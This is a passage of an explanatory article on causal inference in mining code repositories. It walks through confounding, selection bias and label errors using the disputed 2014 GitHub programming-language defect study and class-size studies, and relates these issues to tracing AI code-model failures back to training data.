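# Finding the causes of AI failures in large code corpora: lessons from observational studies of software defects

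## Two kinds of failure and the problem of showing a cause

A software defect, or bug, is a fault in a program's code. For about two decades, researchers have searched public code repositories for the causes of defects, because a repository contains both a program and a dated record of how people wrote and repaired it. They have asked whether some programming languages, coding habits or tools lead to more bugs than others. Nobody can rerun the history of a large program under different conditions, so most of these studies are observational, meaning that researchers try to infer causes from what developers happened to do.

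AI developers now train models on the same repositories. Some of these models write insecure or faulty code, perhaps partly because of the code they learned from. A model failure is any unwanted output or behaviour of a trained model. Tracing such a failure to the training data is hard for much the same reason as tracing a bug to a coding habit. In both cases, two things occur together, and the researcher has to work out whether one caused the other.

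### How code becomes training data

A repository is a project's collection of files together with the history of changes to them, recorded as commits. GitHub, the largest host of public repositories, runs on Git, a program that tracks changes in text files. GitHub's glossary defines a commit as an individual change to a file or set of files. Git stores each commit with a unique identifier, an author, a time and usually a short message. Bug researchers depend heavily on these messages, because a note such as "fix crash on empty input" is often the only sign that the older code had a defect. Bugs that nobody noticed leave no such record. A fork is a personal copy of someone else's repository, which the new owner can change without affecting the original, so the same faulty function can be in many projects at once. Tom's Hardware, in *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code required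 extra 4 million CPU cores*, put GitHub's volume at 7.4 billion commits a month in October 2026, six times the figure of a year earlier.

A training corpus is the body of text and code on which developers train a model, and building one from repositories involves a series of choices. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (*StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, 2024) built The Stack v2 from the GitHub repositories in Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of source code, taking only the latest commit on each one's main branch. They then removed duplicates, files that looked auto-generated or consisted mostly of data, and the code of developers who had asked for its removal. The successor, Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, covers 224 million repositories. Its metadata include each repository's exact commit, its number of stars (marks of approval from GitHub users) and whether it is a fork, as well as each file's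 language, licence and group of near-duplicates. But Hugging Face collected only one snapshot of each repository, as it stood by August 2025, and no Git history. The corpus therefore lacks the commit messages, earlier versions and fixes that bug researchers use, although researchers can use the commit identifier to look for them on GitHub.

Other corpora do include history. In *Git History Is a Pangenome*, Chopra (2026) distinguishes snapshot corpora from full-file history corpora, in which every version of a file is a separate training document, and from edit corpora, in which the model learns from the changes themselves. In a random sample of 306 public repositories, the typical history held the equivalent of 19 copies of the current code. Standard deduplication software, which groups near-identical files and keeps one from each group, cut that to about two copies. But for roughly half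 of all files, it kept an old version that may lack later bug fixes. So knowing that a developer trained a model on a given project is not enough to determine the model's exposure to a given bug, meaning whether and how often the bug was in the training corpus.

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word, part of a word or piece of punctuation. During training, software feeds the model a passage from the corpus, compares its prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. Code models often also learn to fill in a passage cut from a file, using the code on either side, as *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) mentions for the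 StarCoder2 models. Lozhkov and colleagues trained those models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, on 3.3 to 4.3 trillion tokens, with at most five passes over the data. This first, long training on a broad corpus is called pretraining, and later training on a smaller, chosen set is called fine-tuning.

The prediction task does not distinguish good code from bad. If the next line in the file contains a bug, the model scores better by predicting the bug. This makes it plausible that bugs in the corpus lead to bugs in the output, but a model may also write a bug because the coding task is hard, the prompt is misleading or the fine-tuning was poor.

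### Two causal questions

The vocabulary for discussing causes comes largely from medical trials. The treatment is the supposed cause, the unit is whatever receives it, and the outcome is the result the treatment is supposed to change. The counterfactual is the outcome the same unit would have had under a different treatment. In an observational study, something can count as a treatment even if nobody administered it, such as a programmer's choice of Java.

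| | Why does code have defects? | Why does a model fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | A module, file or project | A model, as the product of one training run |
| Treatment | A feature of the code, or of how people wrote it | The presence of certain code in the training corpus |
| Outcome | A defect, usually known only from a later fix | An unwanted output, such as insecure code, on a set of prompts |
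| Counterfactual | The same module without the feature | The same model, trained without that code |

It is easy to confuse what causes defects in code with what causes a model to fail. Suppose that an unsafe way of building database queries appears in a million public files, and that a model writes queries in the same way. A study may prove that this construction makes programs vulnerable without showing that the million files caused the model to use it. The model might have learned it from a few tutorials and behaved the same without those files. Sound code can also make a model fail, for instance by teaching it to call a library function that the library's maintainers have since removed.

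No one can observe the counterfactual in either column. Siebert (2022), in *Applications of statistical causal inference in software engineering*, says the fundamental problem with observational data is that the same subject cannot be both treated and untreated at the same time. Bug researchers work around this by comparing thousands of modules that have the feature with thousands that lack it. A researcher with one released model has only one unit. Its counterfactual is also ambiguous, since "trained without that code" could mean with nothing in its place or with a corrected version, and the two might give different models.

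One possible solution is to study smaller units inside a single model, such as individual snippets, some of which were in the corpus and some not. This restores the large sample but may violate an assumption that Siebert lists as a requirement for causal estimation, that treating one unit must not change the outcome of another. Modules in separate projects come reasonably close to meeting this assumption, but snippets in a corpus may not, since training on them adjusts the same parameters, and what a model learns from one file can change how it completes another, an effect called spillover. Near-copies make the problem worse. The bug fixes that Chopra traced survived in a median of 18 later versions of the files they changed, so in a corpus built from version history, deleting one file may leave the model's exposure almost unchanged.

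The second question also has some advantages. Anyone with access to a model can prompt it ten thousand times and count the failures, whereas bug researchers must wait for someone to find and fix a defect.

### A thousand modules

This invented example shows how a harmless feature of code can appear to cause defects. A company has 1,000 modules, 500 large and 500 small. A code pattern appears in 80% of the large modules and 20% of the small ones. Defects occur in 30% of the large modules and 5% of the small ones, whether or not they contain the pattern.

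| | With the pattern | Defective | Without the pattern | Defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large modules | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Small modules | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 20 (5%) |
| All modules | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 50 (10%) |

The pattern has no effect on defects, since within each size group the defect rate is the same with and without it. The bottom row shows a rate of 25% with the pattern and 10% without it only because the pattern is more common in modules that break anyway. An analyst who looks only at that row might well ban the pattern, which would not reduce defects. Size is a confounder here, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome and so creates a misleading association between them.

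Many things affect how many bugs a module has, but only those that also affect the treatment confound the comparison. Furia and Torkar (2025), in *Mitigating Omitted Variable Bias in Empirical Software Engineering*, simulated data with a true effect of 0.4. When a third variable influenced both treatment and outcome, leaving it out of the analysis gave an estimate of 0.54, and including it brought the estimate back to 0.40. When the third variable influenced only the outcome, leaving it out did not bias the estimate, though the data looked noisier.

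More data would not correct the error. If the company had a million modules in the same proportions, the gap would still be 15 percentage points. With 1,000 modules, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 20 points. With a million, it would shrink to within 0.2 points of 15, and the analyst would be far more certain of the same wrong answer. Furia and Torkar warn that extra data "may just entrench our reliance on the biased estimate".

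Random assignment does help. Suppose the company flips a coin for each module to decide whether programmers write it with the pattern. Each group then gets about 250 large and 250 small modules, and both groups have an expected defect rate of 17.5%. The coin flips balance size without anyone measuring it. On average, they also balance everything else settled beforehand, including the programmer's skill and deadline pressure, because none of those can affect how a coin lands. Chance imbalances remain, but they shrink as the number of modules grows.

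Software companies rarely randomize in this way. Furia and Torkar judge proper experiments on the time scale of real software development to be prohibitively difficult, so the remaining option is to measure the confounder and adjust for it. They tried this on 105 GitHub projects, 45 in Java and 60 in Python, scoring each project's quality from 0 to 1 as the share of its commits not flagged as introducing a bug. Before adjustment, Python projects scored 0.052 lower than Java projects. After adjustment for developer skill, the difference was 0.012, with a 95% interval that included zero. Furia and Torkar present this example as an illustration. They measured skill as each developer's share of bug-free commits, which relies on the same flags as the quality score, so adjusting for it was almost certain to remove part of the difference. They also used sensitivity analysis to examine how much unmeasured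 confounding it would take to overturn the original figure. In one of their scenarios, two fairly weak confounders were enough.

The same thing happens when the outcome is a model's output. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, examined code generated by GPT-3 and found that larger prompts seemed to improve it. After they adjusted for the complexity, length and number of names in each snippet, they found no statistically significant effect. This removes the reason to believe that larger prompts help, though it doesn't show that their effect is zero.

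### Writing the assumptions down

In the example, splitting the modules by size was the right move. It would not have been right in every company, and the table cannot settle which kind of company this is. To decide, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow for each direct effect of one variable on another. A missing arrow is an assumption as well: it means that the analyst takes there to be no direct effect. For the thousand modules the relevant path is

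pattern ← size → defect

Siebert explains that a path of this kind, running back from the treatment through a common cause to the outcome, is called a backdoor path, and that adjusting for the common cause closes it. The adjustment has a formula:

P(defect | do(pattern)) = Σₛ P(defect | pattern, size = s) × P(size = s)

The term "do(pattern)" means that someone sets the pattern by intervention rather than finding it there. The formula weights the defect rate in each size group by that group's share of all modules, which is half for each, giving 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. The calculation without the pattern also gives 17.5%, so the effect is zero. The raw figure of 25% used the size mix among modules that happen to have the pattern, which is 80% large and 20% small.

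Now turn one arrow round. Suppose that the pattern forces programmers to copy long blocks of code, so that using it makes modules large:

pattern → size → defect

Size is now a mediator, a variable through which the treatment produces part or all of its effect. The numbers in the table are unchanged, but if nothing else confounds the comparison, the 15-point gap is a real effect. Splitting the data by size hides that effect, so an analyst who adjusts for size this way will wrongly conclude that the pattern is harmless.

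We cannot tell from the 1,000 rows which of the two graphs is right, because both imply that the gap disappears within each size group. Knowledge from outside the table might settle the question. If the commit history showed that modules were usually large before anyone added the pattern, the second graph would be hard to defend. Some software tries to derive the graph from the data, but *Shaky Structures* (2025) warns that such generators can invent links or miss real ones, and Furia and Torkar point out that data alone cannot establish causal relations without limiting assumptions. A graph makes those assumptions explicit, so critics can challenge each arrow.

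Adjustment does not correct selection bias, which arises when the way cases enter a dataset is related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose the company kept records only of modules that an automatic checker had flagged for containing the pattern or that a user had reported as broken, and that users report every defect. The records would hold all 500 modules with the pattern, 125 of them defective, and only 50 without it, all defective. The pattern would then seem to protect strongly against defects. Splitting the modules by size would not help, because every recorded module without the pattern would be defective, whether large or small.

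Training corpora are also filtered. In *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the code that the developers crawled themselves came only from repositories with at least 10 stars, and Hugging Face skipped forks with fewer than five stars. If a repository can earn stars through either sound code or a famous author, then among starred repositories, those by famous authors will tend to have worse code, even if fame and soundness are unrelated across GitHub. Whether such a filter distorts a study depends on the question being studied, but the researcher has to know that the filter was used.

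### When circumstances flip the coin

In a natural experiment, chance or something close to it assigns the treatment without a researcher's help. Suppose the company has too few licences for an editor template that inserts the pattern, so it installs the template only on computers with even serial numbers. Serial numbers are unrelated to module size, so comparing the two sets of computers is close to assigning the pattern by coin flip. But if the even-numbered computers all went to new recruits, the comparison is confounded again, and only someone who knows how the computers were handed out will notice.

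Researchers use several standard methods to find such comparisons or try to construct them. Difference-in-differences compares the change over time in treated units with the change in untreated ones. Regression discontinuity compares units just above and just below an arbitrary cut-off that determines which units get the treatment. Bug researchers took such methods from economics and medicine and apply them to repositories with long histories and thousands of comparable projects.

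A developer who trains a model controls the whole corpus and could, in principle, randomize which files the model trains on. Outside researchers can seldom do this. Lozhkov and colleagues noted in 2024 that even companies that released their models' parameters had not disclosed the training data, so outsiders could not tell which code the models were trained on. The corpora also now include code that people did not write alone. DeepLearning.AI's *Fresh Data for Coding Models* reports that a 2025 crawl of GitHub contains substantial amounts of code that AI models wrote or helped to write, so one model's failure can become a defect in a repository and then a training example for the next model. Can methods built to find out why code has bugs also find out why a model fails?

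## Programming languages and bug fixes in 729 GitHub projects

Programmers have long argued about whether some languages lead to more bugs than others. Ray, Posnett and colleagues (2014), in *A Large Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, examined 729 GitHub projects in 17 languages and found that eleven of the languages had slightly more or fewer bug fixes than average. Many readers took these differences to be caused by the languages. Berger, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2019), in *On the Impact of Programming Languages on Code Quality*, re-examined the same data and rejected most of the result. The two groups then argued in public, in enough detail that an outsider can check many of their claims.

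### What the 2014 study measured

For each language, Ray and colleagues took the 50 projects with the most stars and dropped any with fewer than 28 commits. The remaining projects had about 1.5 million commits. They assigned each changed file to a language by its file extension, so a project in three languages gave three rows of data.

The outcome was the number of bug-fixing commits. A commit counted as a bug fix if its message contained "error", "bug", "fix", "issue", "mistake", "incorrect", "fault", "defect" or "flaw". This search labelled 566,000 commits as fixes, more than a third of the total.

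Ray and colleagues then fitted a regression, which estimates how the expected number of fixes varies with several variables at once. If μ is the expected number of fixes for one row, the equation is

log μ = β₀ + β₁ log(commits) + β₂ log(age) + β₃ log(size) + β₄ log(developers) + β(language)

The first term, β₀, is a baseline. The next four control for the number of commits, the project's age, its size in lines inserted and its number of developers, because an older, larger or busier project will collect more fixes in any language. The last term has one value for each language and measures how far that language differs from the average across the dataset. Since the equation is in logarithms, the effects multiply. The coefficient for C++ was 0.23, and e to the power 0.23 is about 1.26, so a C++ project should have 26% more fixes than an average project with the same commits, age, size and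 developers. In Ray and colleagues' example, a project with four fixes in an average language would have about five in C++ and about three in Haskell.

The regression requires an assumption about how widely the actual counts scatter around μ. In the Poisson distribution, the simplest one for counts, the variance equals the mean. *Applying Bayesian Analysis Guidelines to Empirical Software Engineering Data* (Furia, Torkar and Feldt, 2021) reports a mean of 501 and a variance of about 15 million for these counts. Ray and colleagues therefore used the negative binomial distribution, whose extra parameter θ allows a larger variance, μ + μ²/θ.

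The number of fixes in a project rises almost in proportion to its commits. The study reported a coefficient of 2.26 for commits, which would mean that doubling a project's commits multiplies its fixes by almost five, but Berger and colleagues found that the code had mixed natural logarithms with logarithms to base 10. Dividing 2.26 by the conversion factor of 2.303 gives 0.98. The language term therefore compares, more or less, the share of each language's commits that the keyword search labelled as fixes.

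C, C++, Objective-C, JavaScript, PHP and Python had more fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell, Ruby, Scala and TypeScript had fewer. Ray and colleagues called the effects small, partly because language accounted for less than 1% of the deviance, a measure of how badly the equation fits the counts. That percentage is a poor guide to the size of the effect because busy projects have more fixes of every kind, so the number of commits alone accounted for 96% of the deviance. Language accounted for 17% of the deviance left after all four controls.

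### Cleaning the data

Berger and colleagues asked for the data and received 3.45 gigabytes of it, along with part of the code. When they reran the main analysis, they got roughly the published results. They then checked whether the contents of the rows matched their labels.

TypeScript, an extension of JavaScript, had the lowest coefficient of any language, at −0.43, which made it look like the most reliable. But its first commit in the dataset dated from 2003, years before the language existed. Most of the files counted as TypeScript were translations of programs' text into other human languages, which are also stored in files ending in .ts. Of the 41 projects labeled TypeScript, only 16 contained any TypeScript. The 2014 paper listed bitcoin, litecoin and qBittorrent as the three most popular TypeScript projects, but all three are C++ programs. Wayne recounts in *This is How Science Happens*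 that the blogger Dan Luu had already spotted the error. Ray and colleagues corrected the labels when they republished the study in 2017 as *A Large-Scale Study of Programming Languages and Code Quality in Github*, and the coefficient rose to 0.15, which was not statistically significant. Berger and colleagues found that about a third of the genuine TypeScript commits belonged to three projects with no runnable code, so they dropped the language.

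V8, Google's engine for running JavaScript, is mainly a C++ program, but in the dataset it had 2,907 commits to JavaScript files and seven to C++ files. The JavaScript files were regression tests, which developers add when they fix a bug to make sure it doesn't come back. The statistical regression therefore attributed bugs in C++ code to JavaScript. Most of the C++ was missing, probably because the dataset included only files ending in .cpp, one of several endings that C++ programmers use. Berger and colleagues deleted V8 but could not restore the missing C++ files of other projects.

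*Rebuttal to Berger et al., TOPLAS 2019* (Ray, Devanbu and Filkov, 2019) argues that writing and repairing tests is a big part of what developers do, and reports that only 22% of the changed JavaScript files in V8 were tests with lines added and none deleted. This is a reasonable case for counting bugs in tests, but it doesn't justify attributing a bug in C++ code to JavaScript.

Berger and colleagues also found 33 projects that shared commits with another project in the dataset. Of these, 18 were variants of bitcoin, including litecoin, terracoin and zetacoin, so a single repair to the common code could count many times as evidence about C++. Ray and colleagues replied that duplicates made up only 1.86% of all commits and were very unlikely to matter. Berger, Maj and colleagues (2019) answered in *FSE/CACM Rebuttal²* that the duplicates were unevenly spread, with a share of 9% for C++ and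 close to 15% for Scala and TypeScript. The coefficient for C++ was still 0.23 after all the cleaning, so Ray and colleagues were right that the duplicates mattered little here, though they had not checked.

Berger and colleagues matched 423 of the projects to their histories on GitHub and found that the dataset lacked about 106,000 commits, or 20%, including 80% of the commits in Perl. They could not add these commits back because they did not have the program that labelled the fixes. Ray and colleagues explain that they counted only files with each language's main ending, which for Perl is .pl, while a few large Perl projects keep most of their code in .pm files. They consider the remaining commits representative, but selecting files by their endings does not remove commits at random and could easily favour one style of project over another. Berger and colleagues read a sample of the missing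 commits and saw no pattern.

The control for the number of developers was also flawed, because it counted the people who entered commits into a project, who are often not the people who wrote them. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, was counted as the developer for 73,038 commits but wrote 11,343 of them.

### From eleven languages to four

Ray and colleagues had tested each language separately against the average. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. With 16 independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or 56%. One common correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% cut-off by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely. Another common method is less strict and controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected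 share of false alarms among the results that pass.

Berger and colleagues applied both, and then made a further allowance for errors in the labelling of fixes. Their published figures give these counts:

| Stage of the analysis | Languages still significant |
|---|---|
| Original study, 2014 | 11 |
| After cleaning the data | 9 (TypeScript and JavaScript drop out) |
| With control of the false discovery rate | 7 (PHP and Python drop out) |
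| With the Bonferroni correction instead | 5 (C and Objective-C drop out as well) |
| With allowance for label errors | 4 (Scala drops out) |

The middle rows use a 5% cut-off, and the last uses the stricter 1% that Berger and colleagues preferred. The four languages that remain are C++, with more bug fixes than average, and Clojure, Haskell and Ruby, with fewer. Berger and colleagues point out that this list has no clear interpretation, because Haskell checks types before a program runs, Clojure does not, and Ruby belongs to a different family of languages from either.

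They made a mistake in describing the middle steps. They wrote that cleaning the data had already eliminated six of the eleven languages, but the reported probabilities for four of those six are below 5%. Ray and colleagues noticed this, and Wayne traces it to the paper's use of a cut-off of 0.005 instead of 0.05. The mistake doesn't affect the final four languages.

The table also shows why Ray and colleagues could describe the reanalysis as a confirmation. Their 2017 version had already dropped its claims about TypeScript and JavaScript, and seven of the nine remaining languages pass Berger and colleagues' own false discovery rate test. The other two, PHP and Python, narrowly miss. Ray and colleagues consider the Bonferroni correction far too conservative. Berger and colleagues answer that the choice between the two methods changes the result only for Ruby. That is true at a cut-off of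 1%, but at 5% the choice changes the results for C and Objective-C.

Much of this dispute is about the threshold for statistical significance, which has little to do with the size of the differences. Cleaning the data hardly changed most of the coefficients. Berger and colleagues call the remaining effects "exceedingly small" because the range of fixes that the equation predicts for a single C++ project overlaps heavily with the range for a Clojure project. That overlap means nobody can predict one project's fixes from its language, but the average difference might still matter. After adjustment for label errors, the coefficients are 0.16 for C++ and −0.15 for Clojure, which implies 36% more fixes in C++ projects than in otherwise similar Clojure projects. Many companies would want to know about a difference of that size if the language caused it.

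### Errors in the labels

The keyword search matched strings of letters, not whole words, so it labelled "Add lazyness to infix operators" as a bug fix because "infix" contains "fix". It also labelled "tabs to spaces formatting fixes" as a bug fix, although that change didn't affect how the program ran.

To estimate how often commits were mislabelled, Berger and colleagues picked 20 projects at random and took ten commits labelled as bug fixes and ten other commits from each. Ten professional developers judged the 400 commits. Three of them reviewed each commit, and the majority decided. They concluded that 36% of the commits labelled as bug fixes were not bug fixes, and that 11% of the other commits were bug fixes.

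Suppose that one language has 35 labelled fixes in every 100 commits and another has 40. To estimate the true number, keep 64% of the labelled fixes and add 11% of the rest:

First language: 0.64 × 35 + 0.11 × 65 = 22.4 + 7.15 = 29.55

Second language: 0.64 × 40 + 0.11 × 60 = 25.6 + 6.6 = 32.2

The gap of 5 shrinks to 2.65. Any gap shrinks in the same proportion, because each extra labelled fix adds 0.64 of a true fix and removes 0.11 of one from the unlabelled group, a net gain of 0.53. Label errors of this kind therefore make the languages look more different than they are. Berger and colleagues used the same rates in a simulation that repeatedly drew a fresh sample of projects, corrected the counts at random and refitted the regression. Averaged over 100,000 rounds, the coefficient for C++ fell from 0.23 to 0.16, and Haskell's moved from −0.23 to −0.12.

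This correction assumes that the error rates are the same in every language. If they differ, the labels can mislead in either direction. In the example, if only 28.4% of the first language's labelled fixes are false, instead of 36%, both languages have 32.2 true fixes per 100 commits, and the whole gap in labelled fixes comes from how people write commit messages. If 20% are false, the first language has 35.15 true fixes per 100 commits and is the worse of the two.

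Berger and colleagues' sample suggests that error rates differ, at least between projects. In DesignPatternsPHP, a collection of teaching examples, 80% of the commits labelled as fixes were not fixes. Many only changed comments, with messages like "fix tiny typo". In the more structured tengine project, the figure was 10%. The search also missed real fixes in gocode, where 40% of the unlabelled commits were fixes, because its developers write that they "close" an issue rather than "fix" it. Each rate is rough because it rests on only about ten commits, but differences in how projects word their commit messages could plausibly produce such rates.

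Nobody in this dispute measured whether such habits cluster by language, which is what matters for comparing languages. A sample of 20 projects has barely one per language. The correction to 2.65 is therefore the best available estimate under an assumption that is probably false, and the true gap could be larger, smaller or reversed.

Ray and colleagues disputed the 36% figure. They re-examined twelve of the supposedly false fixes and judged ten to be real, one false and one debatable. They also cited a precision of 84% for their own method. Berger and colleagues replied that the 84% measures something else, and the 2014 paper supports them. It describes a test of how well software sorted commits already labelled as fixes into types, such as memory errors. That test could not measure how many of the commits were actually fixes.

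As for the twelve commits, Berger and colleagues published the full list of 71 labelled fixes, out of 197, that their developers had rejected. They disagreed with the developers on six. Wayne, who had reviewed a draft of this reply, looked up the eleven commits for which Ray and colleagues had given links, and reported that seven were marked as real defects in the replication's data file. If so, Ray and colleagues had misread the file. But all eleven are on the list of 71, so the mark may have meant something else, perhaps the vote of a single reviewer. Four of the six commits on which Berger and colleagues disagreed with their developers are also among the eleven, so Ray and colleagues were right to question some of the labels. But the method is still unreliable, because even if they were right about all ten, 61 of the 197 labelled fixes, or 31%, would be false.

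### Users, developers and projects

Even perfect labels would not capture bugs that nobody noticed. Derek Jones argues in *A study, a replication, and a rebuttal* (Shape of Code, 2019) that the missing variable is the number of users. Programs with more users get more defect reports, so Jones thinks the study really measured how many people use the programs written in each language.

Jones offers no figures for this and notes that data on user numbers are extremely hard to find. The study's design still makes the idea plausible, because Ray and colleagues took the 50 most popular projects in each language, and the fiftieth in C may well have far more users than the fiftieth in Erlang. None of the four controls would fully remove that difference.

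Tools also affect which bugs people notice. Concurrency errors arise when parts of a program run at the same time. In Go, 92% of the fixes for these errors concerned race conditions, where the result depends on which part finishes first, compared with 41% in C++. Ray and colleagues suspected this was because Go comes with a tool that detects races. A language with a good detector can therefore look worse in this kind of data than one whose users never find the bug.

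Projects also differ in ways that have nothing to do with language. The keyword search labelled 70% of the commits to MySQL, a database program, as fixes, and Ray and colleagues found that this project alone made C and Perl look like the buggiest languages for databases. When Furia and colleagues reanalysed the 2014 data, they first fitted an equation close to the original, then another with a separate term for each project, to capture things such as how its members report and repair bugs. The second equation also allowed the effect of each control to vary by language, and it predicted data left out of the fit much better than the first. They concluded that the question of which languages are more fault-prone has no simple answer, at least in this dataset.

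The programmers themselves may be the most important omission. Ray and colleagues warned in 2014 that certain personality types may prefer certain kinds of language, in which case the language would indicate who was writing the code. Berger and colleagues found that 10% of the developers had made half of the commits, so some programmers influence the data far more than others. *Towards Causal Analysis of Empirical Software Engineering Data* (2023) analyzes the Code Jam programming competition, where entrants work on set problems, so differences in users and program purpose largely disappear. Language had a modest effect on success in the competition, and the entrant's skill and experience mattered much more. Winning a contest is a different outcome from writing software with few bugs, but the result is a reason to consider skill when interpreting the GitHub data.

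Many bugs have little to do with the language, such as a wrong port number in a network connection. In two projects that Berger and colleagues looked at, only 5% of the bugs were related to language. Haskell's coefficient of −0.23 implies about 20% fewer bug fixes than average. If the 5% were typical, a language that prevented every such bug could reduce fixes by only 5%, and reading the coefficient as an effect of language design would require explaining the other 15 points. A language may also help indirectly, for example by making code easier to read, and two projects are too few to settle the question.

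### How an association became an effect

Ray and colleagues say in their rebuttal that they had clearly described associations, not causes, and that "effect" is a normal statistical term for what a regression estimates. In parts of the 2014 paper they are careful, writing that some languages have "a greater association with defects" and listing reporting style as a possible explanation. But they titled its main table with the claim that some languages "induce fewer defects" than others, and they concluded in the 2017 version "that static typing is better than dynamic". Both phrases are hard to read as statements about correlation.

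Berger and colleagues reviewed the papers that had cited the study by December 2018. Many mentioned it only in passing or for its methods. Of the 30 citations that discussed the findings, 26 used causal language and four described only an association. The original authors' later papers accounted for two citations in each group.

Despite the criticism, *Exploring Multi-Programming-Language Commits and Their Impacts on Software Quality* (2023), a study of Apache projects, still credits Ray and colleagues with finding that language design "has a significant but modest effect on software defects".

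Careless reading is only part of the reason. People ask about languages and bugs because they have to choose a language, so they need to know how a different choice would affect their project. An association can tell researchers where to look, so Berger and colleagues are too harsh when they say that, without a causal link, the results are "no more useful than observing that it often rains on Tuesdays". But an association doesn't help a team choose between C++ and Haskell, and a paper on this subject will attract such readers however many warnings it contains.

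### What better data would cure

Many of the faults in the study were record-keeping errors. A researcher repeating it could identify languages from the contents of files, keep one copy of each shared commit, recover the missing files and count authors correctly. They could also label the fixes by reading them. Berger and colleagues estimate that a professional needs about two minutes per commit and put the total at 23 person-months, but two minutes for each of 1.4 million commits comes to about 23 person-years. Checking a few hundred commits in each language would take less time, and would show whether the error rates differ between languages and allow a separate correction for each language.

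Figures on users and on developers' skill would also reduce the confounding, if someone managed to collect them.

Even in a clean dataset, people would have chosen each project's language based on what they were building, what they already knew and whom they worked with. They chose C for operating systems, for example, and JavaScript for web pages. Berger and colleagues did not attempt a new study with clean data, because they doubt that mining GitHub can meaningfully answer the question. That may be too pessimistic, since a project that switches languages can at least be compared with its own past. But a larger, cleaner version of the 2014 dataset would mostly produce a more precise estimate of the same association.

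Better data also would not show whether size is a confounder or a mediator here. Wayne notes that some languages need fewer lines than others for the same task, so holding size constant may have removed part of the effect both groups were trying to measure.

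## Class size and faults, and the choice of what to hold constant

The language studies left open whether size is a confounder or a mediator. Researchers studying faults in classes have argued over the same question since the late 1990s. A class, the basic unit of an object-oriented program, bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it. Design metrics are counts meant to show how complicated a class is, such as the number of other classes it depends on. Many early studies found that classes with high scores had more faults. Companies hoped to use the scores to choose classes for extra testing or to set upper limits for programmers.

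El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, pointed out that almost all of these studies had ignored class size. Large classes score high on most metrics, and they may have more faults simply because they contain more code.

### 174 classes

El Emam and colleagues examined 174 classes from a C++ framework that developers were reusing in commercial telephone-switching software. The outcome was whether a class had at least one fault that had caused a failure for a user. The framework's developers had recorded a reason for every change, so nobody had to use keywords to guess which changes were fixes, as Ray and colleagues later did. There were 192 faults in 70 of the classes.

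For each metric, they fitted two logistic regressions, which estimate the odds of a fault (the probability of a fault divided by the probability of none):

log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × metric

log(odds) = β₀ + β₁ × metric + β₂ × size

Size was the number of lines of code, excluding comments. The last two columns below give the factor by which the odds of a fault change when the metric rises by one standard deviation, so 1 means no association.

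| Metric | Correlation with size | Size ignored | Size held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods, weighted by their complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Methods in the class plus those they call directly | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to the inherited ones | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| Coupling (number of other classes it is tied to) | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Lack of cohesion (methods that share no data) | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

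About 40% of the classes had a fault, which corresponds to odds of 0.67. Multiplying those odds by 1.74, the factor for the first metric, gives a probability of 54%, so that metric seemed to matter a good deal. When size was included in the equation, none of the five factors differed significantly from 1, while a one-standard-deviation increase in size multiplied the odds by between 1.86 and 2.80.

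El Emam and colleagues also checked whether differences between programmers could explain the result. They knew the main developer of 159 of the classes, and adding a separate term for each of the 14 developers did not change which metrics were significant.

This is good evidence that earlier studies had exaggerated the metrics' importance, but weak evidence that design has no effect. When a metric has a correlation of 0.88 with size, few classes are both short and complicated, so the data can hardly separate the metric's effect from that of size. The published probabilities imply a 95% interval of about 0.3 to 1.9 for the first metric's factor after adjustment, which includes the original 1.74. For coupling, the interval is about 0.7 to 1.5, which includes the original 1.39.

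Results from other data were less clear-cut. El Emam and colleagues reanalysed an older dataset of 32 C++ classes and found six design metrics that were still associated with defects after adjustment for size. *A Validation of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) then tested 24 metrics on 85 classes from another telecommunications system. Four were still associated with faults after adjustment for size, including coupling, which had not been in the larger system. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 24 tests at the 5% level, so at least some of the four associations are probably real.

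### Does size come first?

A version of the 174-class study appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering* in 2001, and Evanco (2003) objected to it in the same journal, in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*. A confounder must come before the treatment in the causal order, but a class's size can't be measured any earlier than many of its design metrics. Evanco concluded that size does not qualify as a confounder and that adding it to the equation can produce internally inconsistent models.

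Evanco is right that programmers do not write the lines before choosing the design, but a line count taken after the design can still reflect a cause that existed before it. For example, a class that must handle twenty kinds of message has a big job before anyone designs it, and that job may lead to both many dependencies and many lines.

El Emam and colleagues also did not settle whether size affects the metrics or the metrics affect size. In explaining their causal diagram, they call the link from size to faults causal, but describe the link between size and the metrics only as an association. Whether size should be held constant depends on the direction of that second link.

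### Three graphs for one set of data

The table of the thousand modules was consistent with two opposite graphs. Real cases are usually more complicated and may fit a third graph, in which neither of the obvious analyses is right.

Suppose a researcher measures coupling, size and faults in a very large number of classes, each in standard deviations. Coupling and size have a correlation of 0.8, coupling and faults 0.5, and size and faults 0.58. A linear regression of faults on coupling alone gives a coefficient of 0.5. Adding size to the regression gives 0.1 for coupling and 0.5 for size. The two coefficients for coupling are related in a simple way:

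0.5 = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5

The raw coefficient of coupling equals the adjusted one plus 0.4, which is the slope of size on coupling (0.8) times the coefficient of size (0.5). This follows from the arithmetic of least squares, so it holds for any causal graph, but the meaning of the 0.4 depends on the graph.

In the first graph, size leads to coupling:

coupling ← size → faults, with a direct arrow coupling → faults

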